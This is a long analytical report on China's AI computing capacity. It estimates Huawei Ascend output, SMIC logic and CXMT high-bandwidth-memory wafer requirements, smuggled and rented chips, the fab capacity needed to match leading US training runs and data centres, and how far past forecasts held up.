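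Adding those to Nvidia's 23 million gives at least 28 million, and China's 1.1 million is about 4% of that. The ratio is almost the same for Huawei and Nvidia alone, so those two companies are a good proxy for their countries. Including Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's accelerators would lower the ratio a little. American companies design all the chips in the American total, but they depend on factories in Taiwan and mostly on Korean memory, and they sell some of the chips abroad.

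### What China owns and what it can use

China's share of existing AI chips is larger than its share of new production because Chinese companies have bought many chips from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by then, and Epoch AI estimates that perhaps 16 million of them were already running. Google alone owned about 5 million.

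The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines an estimate based on indictments and press reports of chips leaving legal supply chains with one based on the number and size of sellers in China. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000. The rest depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected, so the median could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Including the median estimate raises China's share to roughly 9%.

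Rented chips raise the total further. ChinaTalk's estimate for early 2026 includes them:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The largest and least certain item is the US compute that China rents through the cloud, which *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates at 670,000 to 9 million. The November 2026 export rule could reduce these rentals.

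In a second ChinaTalk article with the same title, Nick Corvino reached 2.8 million by estimating the work China's chips do. He estimated that 237,000 H100-equivalents were constantly busy answering requests. After allowing for idle time and adding chips for training, he got an installed base of 558,000. He then divided that by 20%, the share of all China's chips he assumed were working at any moment. The match only weakly supports the first estimate, because assuming 10% would give 5.6 million and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million. The method also seems to count some idle time twice. Dividing only the busy chips by 20% gives about 1.4 million.

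China may not be able to put all the computing power in the 2.8 million total into one model. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use their rented chips for large training runs because of the distance. A run inside a single foreign data centre would avoid that problem, but the rented chips are spread over many sites, and Chinese rules can make it hard to send data abroad. In China, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

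Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. A developer that gathered enough of China's existing chips could do this for one training run, but the country as a whole can't while Huawei makes only a quarter as many chips as Nvidia.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of AI computing at about 11% when measured in gigawatts of power, roughly twice its share in H100-equivalents, because the chips it owns do less work per watt. The forecast assumes the share in gigawatts will grow to 15% by 2031. China's share in H100-equivalents is probably falling for now. If China adds 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own chips and 250,000 H200s in 2026, while the world adds at least 28 million H100-equivalents, its share of owned chips will drop from about 9% to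 7%, not counting new smuggling.

### Would slower AI progress favour China?

Patel thinks that China could eventually outproduce the United States and its allies if AI takes long enough to pay off. His argument depends on American investment in data centres, which he put at nearly a trillion dollars for 2026. If AI earns high returns, American companies can reinvest the money and pull further ahead. If returns are disappointing, they will spend less, while China continues to build a complete supply chain of its own. He thinks China could then catch up by around 2035, though he stresses that forecasts that far ahead are very uncertain.

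American investment hasn't slowed yet. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. McGuire cites a Goldman Sachs projection that American cloud companies will spend nine times as much as Chinese ones in 2027, up from seven times as much in 2025.

China could plausibly keep expanding, but Patel's timetable is demanding. He guesses that China could make around 100 DUV lithography machines a year by 2030, while its best-known producer plans only 20 immersion machines for 2027. At the earlier estimate of 420 to 1,160 wafers a month per scanner, 100 immersion machines would add capacity for 42,000 to 116,000 wafers a month. That would be a large annual increase if the machines worked well and fabs could get everything else they need.

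A domestic supply chain would be safer from export controls but not necessarily more productive, as CXMT's trouble with HBM shows. Weak returns on AI would also hurt Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, so the Chinese state might have to pay for much more of the expansion.

When Huawei could catch up with Nvidia depends heavily on how fast Nvidia's output grows. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia produces 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028, if Huawei uses Chinese HBM. If the ratio kept halving every two years, Huawei would catch up in about 2041. If instead Nvidia's output stopped growing at 100 million H100-equivalents a year, and Huawei's reached 15 million in 2030, as in the optimistic case, and then doubled every year, Huawei would pass Nvidia in 2033. American companies would still own most of the chips made in earlier years, so China would need several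 more years of higher production to match their total computing power.

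## How much fab capacity would match leading US training compute?

A factory starting about 900 advanced logic wafers a month could, in a year, make enough processor dies to repeat the largest AI training run of known size. Matching the computing power of the largest American AI data centre would take about 5,800 wafers a month, and matching all the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 would take about 119,000. The HBM for the same accelerators would need three to eight times as many wafers as the logic, depending on yield.

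These figures are for the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 2026 chip that uses HBM, with both logic and memory made in China.

### Three possible targets

The smallest target is a single training run. The largest run whose compute Epoch AI has been able to estimate is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Doing that much 16-bit arithmetic in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, or 353,000 Ascend 950DTs at 30%.

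American labs have probably done larger training runs since Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run would now use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4's. But when a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI sometimes has to infer training compute from a model's benchmark scores, so nobody outside the labs knows exactly how large the newest runs are.

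The largest data centre gives a rough upper limit on the compute for a single training run. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceXAI's site in Memphis has 1.11 million H100-equivalents, 946 megawatts of power for its computing hardware and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could do about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly eight times the Grok 4 figure. But SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so a single run would normally get less.

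Colossus 2 was the largest site by power capacity in September 2026. By November, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle had passed it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2 still has more computing power. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so either site could have the larger power capacity.

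A leading lab needs much more than enough chips for one run, because it also has to serve customers and test new ideas. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five American labs were using at the end of 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
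| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its power capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

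These fleets have grown since. In March 2026 Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, and about 10 by the end of 2027. OpenAI's 2025 fleet and Colossus 2 give a range of 0.9 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that range, 5.5 gigawatts is equivalent to between 5 and 6.5 million H100s. The calculations below use 6 million.

The largest target is a year of American chip production. Nvidia will make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Google's TPUs bring the total to at least 28 million. China would not need to match this to train a frontier model. Epoch AI finds that the five leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Other companies and other kinds of work used the rest, and China would also want computing power for that work.

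### Logic wafers

Each Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm², and a 300 mm wafer holds about 143 of them before defects. The number of finished chips per wafer is then:

chips per wafer = gross dies × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

If half of a wafer's 143 dies work and 90% of the two-die packages succeed, the wafer yields about 32 chips (143 × 0.5 ÷ 2 × 0.9). Each chip counts as roughly half an H100, so a wafer yields about 16 H100-equivalents. One million H100-equivalents therefore need about 62,000 wafers, or 5,200 a month for a year. Epoch AI uses a similar formula to estimate how many wafers American chip designers consume.

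The 50% die yield is an assumption. It lies between 35%, the share of dies that would have no defects at the defect density used earlier, and 72%, the most that Huawei could use by switching off faulty cores. But dies with cores switched off are slower. If every chip were the 28-core version, at 0.41 of an H100, a million H100-equivalents would take about 6,300 wafers a month instead of 5,200.

The 90% packaging yield assumed here is higher than the 80% that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, but lower than the 95 to 99% that Epoch gives for TSMC's most mature packaging process, which has been used to make AI chips in volume for years.

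The result fits a supply-side estimate by Patel and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. About 80 of those older, 665 mm² dies fit on a wafer. At 50% yield, making a million in a year would take 2,100 wafers a month, or just under 5% of the 45,000 a month they thought SMIC could make.

### Memory wafers

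The smaller version of the 950DT, with 96 gigabytes, probably has four HBM stacks, each eight DRAM dies high. Two million of these chips make one million H100-equivalents. The memory calculation goes like this:

1. Two million chips need 8 million working stacks.
2. Eight million stacks contain 64 million DRAM dies.
3. A wafer holds about 552 dies if each is 115 mm².
4. If 25% of the dies end up in a working stack, the fab must start about 463,000 wafers, or 39,000 a month for a year. At 70%, it needs about 14,000 a month.
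5. One package in ten fails and wastes its memory, which raises the two figures to about 43,000 and 15,000.

CXMT's HBM seems to yield about 25%, while SK hynix's yields about 70%. The calculations below use the figures that include packaging losses.

The assumed die area of 115 mm² may be slightly too small. Epoch AI uses a standard footprint of 11 by 11 mm, or 121 mm², for an HBM stack, which would raise the number of wafers by about 5%. Each stack also has a base die, which would add another eighth to the number of wafers if the memory maker had to produce it on the same kind of wafer with the same losses.

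One logic wafer gives about 16 H100-equivalents, but one HBM wafer provides enough memory for only about 2 at 25% yield or 5.4 at 70%. China therefore needs about eight HBM wafers per logic wafer at the lower yield, or about three at the higher one, to use all of a logic fab's output.

The silicon interposers need wafers too. The logic dies and HBM stacks of a 950DT cover about 1,300 mm². With the input/output dies and some space between parts, the interposer might be 1,600 mm². A wafer would hold about 27 of them, so a million H100-equivalents would need nearly 7,000 interposer wafers a month, somewhat more than the number of logic wafers needed. Interposers have no transistors and much coarser wiring than a processor, so older factories can make them.

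### Which input runs short?

The table gives the number of wafers China would have to start each month for a year. The last column compares this with the roughly 10,000 to 20,000 advanced logic wafers a month that Chinese fabs could spare from phone chips in 2026, and with the 30,000 HBM wafers a month that CXMT is forecast to be starting by the end of the year.

| Target | H100-equivalents | Logic wafers | HBM wafers at 25% yield | HBM wafers at 70% yield | What runs short |
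|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4-size run in 100 days | 0.18 million | 900 | 7,600 | 2,700 | Neither |
| Colossus 2 | 1.11 million | 5,800 | 48,000 | 17,000 | HBM at 25% yield |
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 9,000 | 75,000 | 27,000 | HBM at 25% yield |
| One lab's fleet at the end of 2026 | 6 million | 31,000 | 257,000 | 92,000 | Both |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | 119,000 | 990,000 | 350,000 | Both |
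| Nvidia and Google's TPUs in 2026 | 28 million | 145,000 | 1.2 million | 430,000 | Both |

Chinese factories could make enough chips to repeat the Grok 4 run, even with poor HBM yields. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for about 450,000 950DTs, and the run needs 353,000. CXMT's progress this year suggests that those stacks will arrive late, perhaps in 2027, and other Chinese designers will want a share of them. Huawei's other customers would also have to let one developer take most of a year's supply.

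The fab capacity needed to match a site like Colossus 2 depends largely on HBM yield. At a 25% yield, CXMT would need to start 48,000 wafers a month for a year, and on the published forecast it won't reach that rate until late 2027. At 70%, the wafer starts forecast for the end of 2026 would be enough. A large improvement in yield would therefore help more than adding the next fab.

Even a modest data centre needs a lot of memory. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* projects that Huawei's Horinger data centre will add 75,600 of the 950DTs to its older chips. At the yields used here, making the new chips would take about 2,300 logic wafers and 19,500 HBM wafers, and they would provide only 38,000 H100-equivalents.

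A Chinese copy of Colossus 2 would need more power than the original. Horinger now has 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.85 at Colossus 2. At Horinger's efficiency, matching Colossus 2 would take 2.3 gigawatts. Most of Horinger's chips are 910Cs, so a site using only 950DTs might be somewhat more or less efficient.

No realistic improvement in yield would let China match Nvidia's output. The logic chips alone would take 119,000 wafers a month, more than China's target of 100,000 for 2027–28, even if none of that capacity went to phones. At the rate estimated earlier for ASML's NXT:1980i scanner, this would occupy about 285 machines, and China has about 270. The HBM would take as many wafers as CXMT's entire DRAM production at the end of 2026, even if CXMT's yields were as good as SK hynix's.

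The 950PR probably doesn't use HBM, so Huawei could get closer to the fleet targets for peak speed by making more 950PRs. The logic figures in the table would stay the same, but the chips would train models and generate answers more slowly.

### Wafers per gigawatt

These figures can be checked against Patel's count of the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which is 55,000 at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Nvidia's power figures imply that a gigawatt runs about 400,000 Rubins, with the combined compute of 3.5 million H100s.

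The table compares this with the 950DT, assuming that each Ascend uses 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the site's other power use. The memory ranges run from 70% yield to 25% yield.

| | 1 GW of Rubins | 1 GW of 950DTs | 950DTs matching 1 GW of Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 400,000 | 830,000 | 7.1 million |
| H100-equivalents | 3.5 million | 0.42 million | 3.5 million |
| Advanced logic wafers | 61,000 | 26,000 | 220,000 |
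| Memory wafers | 170,000 | 77,000 to 215,000 | 650,000 to 1.8 million |
| Site power | 1 GW | 1 GW | 8.5 GW |

A gigawatt of Ascend chips takes fewer than half as many logic wafers as a gigawatt of Rubin chips, but provides only about an eighth of the computing power. Comparing Chinese and American data centres by electrical capacity therefore makes the Chinese ones look much more capable than they are.

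Rubin needs about 2.8 memory wafers for each logic wafer, and the 950DT needs about three if HBM yield is 70%. The two ratios agree partly by luck, because Patel's count appears to cover other chips in the rack as well as the accelerators, and Rubin has three times as much HBM as the 96-gigabyte 950DT. Still, the agreement suggests that the memory calculation is about right, and that a country with good yields needs roughly three memory wafers for every logic wafer.

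The method used for the Ascend gives only 15,000 to 26,000 wafers for 400,000 Rubins, assuming two dies of about 800 mm² each, 50 to 85% die yield and 95% packaging yield. Patel's 3 nm figure is two to three and a half times as large, but it includes the other chips in the rack, which could account for much of the difference. The wafer estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* are also narrower than Patel's because they leave out ordinary processors and networking.

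A Chinese cluster needs these other chips too. CloudMatrix 384 has more switch chips than accelerators. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes Huawei's fastest network switches and its data-centre processors, and that shell companies place the orders. If SMIC had to make them instead, the logic figures in this section would rise and might double. Some of the switches might perform well enough if made on an older process, which would limit the increase.

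Actual American wafer use gives another check. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's supply of 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025, which totalled 3.2 to 3.5 million. Their share was roughly 400,000 wafers, or 33,000 a month. Epoch's more detailed quarterly estimates put Nvidia's share at 7.4%, or about 24,000 a month.

Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips that year, so it got at least 16 from each wafer. At the same rate, the 5.9 million chips expected in 2026 would need about 31,000 wafers a month. Huawei would need 119,000 wafers a month for the same computing power, nearly four times as many. SMIC's lower transistor density explains up to a factor of two of this gap, and its lower yield explains much of the rest.

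Epoch's 2025 figures also show that memory and packaging ran short before logic in the United States. The same four companies took more than 90% of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by HBM. AI companies could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, but there was little spare HBM to buy.

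Comparing chips by peak speed probably makes Chinese chips look better than they are, because it ignores the time spent moving data between chips. In an interview with Dylan Patel, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why the industry couldn't go back to 7 nm. Nvidia's 7 nm A100 does about 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a much newer Blackwell chip does only about three times as many. Dylan Patel answered that big models run on many chips, and that data slows down whenever it leaves a chip. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes per second or more, at least ten times as fast as between chips in a rack. A denser process fits more computing into each chip, so less data has to move between chips.

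Patel gives the example of Blackwell, which at 100 tokens per second runs models such as DeepSeek's about 20 times as fast as Hopper, the H100's generation, although its peak speed is only two or three times as high. This example is about answering users quickly, and a training run can hide more of the communication delay. The two chips are also made on similar processes, so much of the difference comes from networking and software. But if Ascends lose more time to communication than Nvidia's chips do, a Chinese developer would need more wafers than a calculation from peak speeds would give.

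### How the assumptions change the answer

The next table starts from the Grok 4-size run and changes one assumption at a time. The base case assumes 50% logic yield, 25% HBM yield, 90% packaging yield, 30% utilisation in 16-bit training and a 100-day run. It also assumes that the factories produce for 12 months and that the developer uses every chip for the run.

| Change | Logic wafers a month | HBM wafers a month |
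|---|---|---|
| Base case | 900 | 7,600 |
| 35% of logic dies work | 1,300 | 7,600 |
| 70% of logic dies work | 650 | 7,600 |
| HBM yield is 70% | 900 | 2,700 |
| HBM stacks are 12 dies high | 900 | 11,300 |
| 80% of packages work | 1,000 | 8,500 |
| Utilisation is 15% | 1,800 | 15,000 |
| Utilisation is 40% | 700 | 5,700 |
| Training uses 8-bit arithmetic | 500 | 4,000 |
| The run lasts 200 days | 450 | 3,800 |
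| Factories have 6 months | 1,800 | 15,000 |
| Factories have 24 months | 450 | 3,800 |
| A quarter of the chips do the run | 3,700 | 30,000 |

Logic yield affects how many logic wafers are needed but not how many HBM wafers, because factories test the logic dies before packaging them with HBM. Utilisation, build time and the share of chips used for training change both numbers by the same proportion.

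The number of wafers needed depends heavily on these assumptions, and several of them could be wrong in the same direction. With 35% logic yield, 15% utilisation and a quarter of the chips in use, the run needs about 10,400 logic wafers and 61,000 HBM wafers a month. With 70% yields for both logic and HBM, 40% utilisation, 8-bit training and every chip in use, it needs about 260 logic wafers and 1,100 HBM wafers a month. The high figure is 40 times the low one for logic and 56 times for HBM.

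People may overlook the share of chips used for training more often than any other assumption. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and development and serving users. In 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs. Epoch AI finds the same pattern at other labs. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), it compared what each spent on computing with the training compute of the models it released about a quarter later.

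A lab can move chips between kinds of work, so it doesn't need a separate set for each. If it put all its chips on one run for 100 days, the run would take 27% of the year's computing time. But its customers wouldn't accept three months without service, and its researchers need experiments to decide how to design the run. A Chinese developer could save a lot of computing time by copying published methods instead of repeating the experiments, though it would then tend to stay behind the labs it copied.

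If the developer wants all its chips within a year of the first wafer starts, Epoch AI's five-month lag between starting a wafer and having finished chips leaves the memory fab only about seven months to start all the wafers. The base case then requires about 13,000 HBM wafers a month instead of 7,600. A longer build needs fewer wafers a month, but the first chips age while they sit idle or do other work until the last ones arrive.

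### Why the target moves

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a fab sized for today's largest run and built in two years would open when the largest run was 25 times as big. On the same trend, the largest run two years after Grok 4 would need about 23,000 logic wafers a month for a year. It would also need 68,000 HBM wafers a month at 70% yield, or 190,000 at 25%.

Epoch AI finds that longer training runs have contributed about a third of that growth since 2018. If they contribute a third of a fivefold annual increase, measured on a logarithmic scale, the hardware only has to become about 2.9 times as powerful each year. Chinese developers can also train for longer. But runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer that starts later with better chips and methods can still finish first. Epoch thinks the trend could end after 2027, and labs would then have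 to accept slower growth or use more chips.

Data centres have grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. The next table gives the number of wafers needed to match some of the sites now planned or under construction.

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents | Logic wafers a month | HBM wafers a month at 70% yield |
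|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, expanded | Early 2027 | 1.8 million | 9,500 | 28,000 |
| Google DeepMind, Goodnight | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 10,400 | 31,000 |
| QTS, Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 3.5 million | 18,000 | 54,000 |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 19,000 | 57,000 |

These plans imply slower growth than the recent trend of doubling every seven months. Hyperion would have 3.3 times the computing power of Colossus 2 about a year and a half later, while the trend would give almost six times. Sites can be delayed or expanded, and developers can spread a training run across several of them. When Epoch AI launched its data-centre tracker, it estimated that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if current trends continued. That would take 13,000 logic wafers a month, and 38,000 HBM wafers a month at 70% yield.

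Huawei's newer chips won't greatly reduce the number of wafers needed. The 960DT is probably faster because it uses more silicon, so each logic wafer would still provide about 16 H100-equivalents, or perhaps 20% more once SMIC's N+4 process arrives. The 960DT also has more memory relative to its speed, so a million H100-equivalents would need 50% more HBM wafers if the capacity and size of the DRAM dies stay the same.

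China's HBM supply could nevertheless grow quickly from its low starting point. CXMT is forecast to start 3.3 times as many HBM wafers at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026. If its yield also rose from 25% to 70%, its output of working memory would grow about ninefold. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output will grow a little over fourfold between 2026 and 2028, so China would be catching up in annual production. The record for a single site would grow about elevenfold in two years if it kept doubling every seven months. China could therefore gain on Nvidia's total output and still fall further behind at the largest sites, unless it concentrated more of its chips in one place.

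## How far can the estimates be trusted?

Nobody outside Huawei and its suppliers has counted the Ascend chips they make, so estimates of China's output rest on indirect evidence, much of it from a few sources. Even if the estimates contain large errors, Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia. But the estimated date when China will have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could easily be wrong by a year or more.

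### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Teardowns | Who made a chip's parts and how dense its circuits are | How many chips the factory made, and at what yield |
| Company filings | Revenue, spending and main products, with legal penalties for lying | Anything the company doesn't report separately, such as SMIC's 7 nm lines |
| Customs data | The value of chipmaking machines entering a country | Which fab received them and whether they run |
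| Satellite images | The size of a building and its outdoor power and cooling equipment | What is installed inside and how well it works |
| Supplier revenues | Sudden changes in orders | What the money paid for and who finally received it |
| Leaks to reporters | Plans and yields that no company publishes | How much the source knew and why they talked |
| Analysts' models | What follows from a set of assumptions | Whether the assumptions are right |

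Teardowns give the firmest facts, but only about the samples examined. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a teardown in which TechInsights found TSMC dies and Korean memory in an Ascend 910C. This proves that Huawei used foreign parts, but other 910Cs could still contain SMIC dies. Teardowns also lag behind new products. According to Tom's Hardware, TechInsights has measured the smallest features on CXMT's fourth-generation DRAM but hasn't yet examined the fifth generation, so CXMT's figures for the newer chips are unchecked.

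Company filings have corrected at least one large error. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* relayed a Korean report that CXMT was converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM, which would be 53,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month. But CXMT's filings showed that about 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory, and Wang and colleagues concluded that only about 5,000 wafers a month went to HBM. The Korean report may have described a plan rather than current production.

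Filings are less reliable about the future. In December 2025 CXMT told investors to expect a loss of 0.6 to 1.6 billion yuan for that year. It later reported a profit of 1.87 billion yuan, because memory prices had risen so fast.

Customs data can show China buying machines long before it makes any chips with them. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026), part of a paid data service, tracks imports of chipmaking machines by region. But Chinese companies often order several years' worth of equipment before a new rule takes effect, so a jump in imports may be a poor guide to next year's output. Machines can also reach China through third countries. Patel and colleagues think Chinese companies may have diverted more than $30 billion of imported equipment to Huawei's network of fabs.

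Epoch AI estimates the amount of HBM smuggled through two Samsung distributors mainly from supplier revenues, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. But The Standard reports that grey-market HBM typically costs several times what HBM costs outside China. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would pay for a third as much memory, and the 80,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI attributes to smuggled HBM in 2026 would fall to about 27,000. The method could also miss smuggling through other companies. Wang and colleagues describe Chinese companies recovering HBM for their own chips from partly assembled modules shipped through third countries.

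Estimates of smuggled accelerators have a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* relies on a guess about how much smuggling went undetected. Its median lies within the ranges of two other estimates, but those ranges are so wide that this is weak confirmation. Legal purchases are much easier to count. ChinaTalk estimates them at 395,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents, so the top of its range is 1.4 times the bottom, compared with more than five times for Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips.

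### Many figures from a few sources

Many of the published numbers come from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that employs Patel and Wang. Epoch AI's model of Huawei uses three important inputs from the firm: the stockpile of 13 million HBM stacks, the forecast of CXMT's HBM wafers, and the estimate of world HBM production that Epoch uses to derive Nvidia's output. When Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree about China's HBM shortage, they are often using the same data.

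Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 also matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. However, half of that total comes from Huawei's reported target of 750,000 950PR chips. If the newspaper's sources were describing the same plans, the match doesn't show that Huawei will meet them.

The Wire China reviewed a report that Nvidia gave the US government in 2025 to argue for more chip sales to China. Its figures came from SemiAnalysis, CSIS, Reuters, and banks and brokers such as Morgan Stanley and Bernstein, with no new modelling by Nvidia. An official who read both the report and SemiAnalysis's articles might have thought that two well-informed companies had independently reached similar conclusions.

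News coverage also repeats sources. Chen's *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* cites a Korean newspaper, which cites SemiAnalysis. A reader could mistake this one forecast for three.

Figures can also change when other writers repeat them. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, but The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* gives the year as 2025. McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but that looks like its forecast for 2026. He also calls 800,000 chips in 2025 double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier.

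Independent evidence supports the claim that HBM is scarce. Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its HBM controls, the prices of Chinese accelerators have risen sharply, and Huawei designed the 950PR to work without ordinary HBM. SemiAnalysis's view that logic dies are plentiful is less certain. The House Select Committee on China cites a November 2025 report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei priority. The government would have little need to ration if SMIC had plenty of spare capacity, though the priority may have been for phone chips as well as Ascends.

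### The Commerce Department's 200,000 chips

The best-known failed estimate came from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis now estimate the year's output at about 800,000.

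The figures may not count the same thing. Kessler spoke of Ascend chips in general, as Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported, but Pakistan Today took him to mean only the 910C. The Wire China reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the same number for all the advanced chips China could make.

Even if Kessler counted only 910Cs, the two estimates would still differ, because Patel and colleagues put 2025 shipments of that chip alone at 653,000. Counting only Chinese-made dies might explain the difference, since Huawei could have relied on its stock of TSMC dies. But Patel and colleagues thought SMIC was making enough dies for about 1.5 million Ascends that year. If they were right, Kessler's number was much too low even as a count of Chinese-made dies.

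Kessler also said that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China, which suggests that he meant finished products. If so, he was wrong by a factor of four.

Six months later, US officials probably made the opposite mistake and overestimated Huawei's output. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, they concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, whereas Epoch AI estimates 430,000. John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the decision to allow H200 sales.

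### How other forecasts turned out

Private forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Wccftech's *Huawei will likely sell over 700,000 units of its Ascend 910* reports that the bank Mizuho expected more than 700,000 units. Nvidia's report gave 1 million. The later figures in this table are also estimates or news reports, so a close match doesn't prove that a forecast was right.

| Forecast | Later figure | Direction of error |
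|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department: at most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | About 800,000 | Too low, if it meant finished chips |
| Mizuho: more than 700,000 in 2025 | About 800,000 | Consistent |
| Patel and colleagues: 805,000 in 2025 | About 800,000 | Very close |
| Nvidia: 1 million in 2025 | About 800,000 | Somewhat high |
| US officials: a few million 910Cs in 2026 | 430,000 | Much too high |
| Patel and colleagues: 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs from Chinese HBM in 2026 | 1.5 million Ascends with all kinds of memory | Too low as a guide to total output |
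| DIGITIMES: CXMT's HBM3 in mass production in 2026 | Unlikely in 2026 | Too early |
| DIGITIMES: CXMT's Shanghai packaging plant open by the end of 2025 | End of 2026 | A year too early |
| Liang and Li: CXMT's HBM3E in 2027 | Trial run in 2026, with limited production due by the end of the year | Somewhat too late, if limited production starts on time |
| DIGITIMES: CXMT's capacity at up to 300,000 wafers a month in 2026 | 350,000 | Too low |

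SemiAnalysis overestimated how much HBM Chinese companies would make in 2026. It expected about 2 million stacks, while Epoch AI's later estimate implies about 1.5 million if a fifth of packages fail, and even that now looks high. But SemiAnalysis underestimated the number of Ascend chips for that year, because Huawei had more foreign HBM left than expected and also used slower memory. Its forecast that CXMT would probably make HBM3E in 2026 has held up better.

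CXMT's record depends on whether one looks at first production or volume. Tom's Hardware reported in 2024 that CXMT's HBM2 had arrived two years early, but HBM was still a negligible part of the company's sales at the end of 2025.

CXMT's next product, HBM3, fell behind its forecast instead. In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* forecast mass production in 2026. By January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described CXMT's HBM as still in early verification. In April, Tsai's *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026* relayed Korean reports of further delay. HBM3E then reached a trial run before the 2027 launch date given in Liang and Li's *CXMT targets 2027 HBM3E launch as China races to close HBM gap*, but even limited production was due only by the end of 2026.

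Forecasters have been too cautious about how fast CXMT would expand production of ordinary DRAM, which it already knew how to make. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. Nine months later, it expected 500,000 by the end of 2028.

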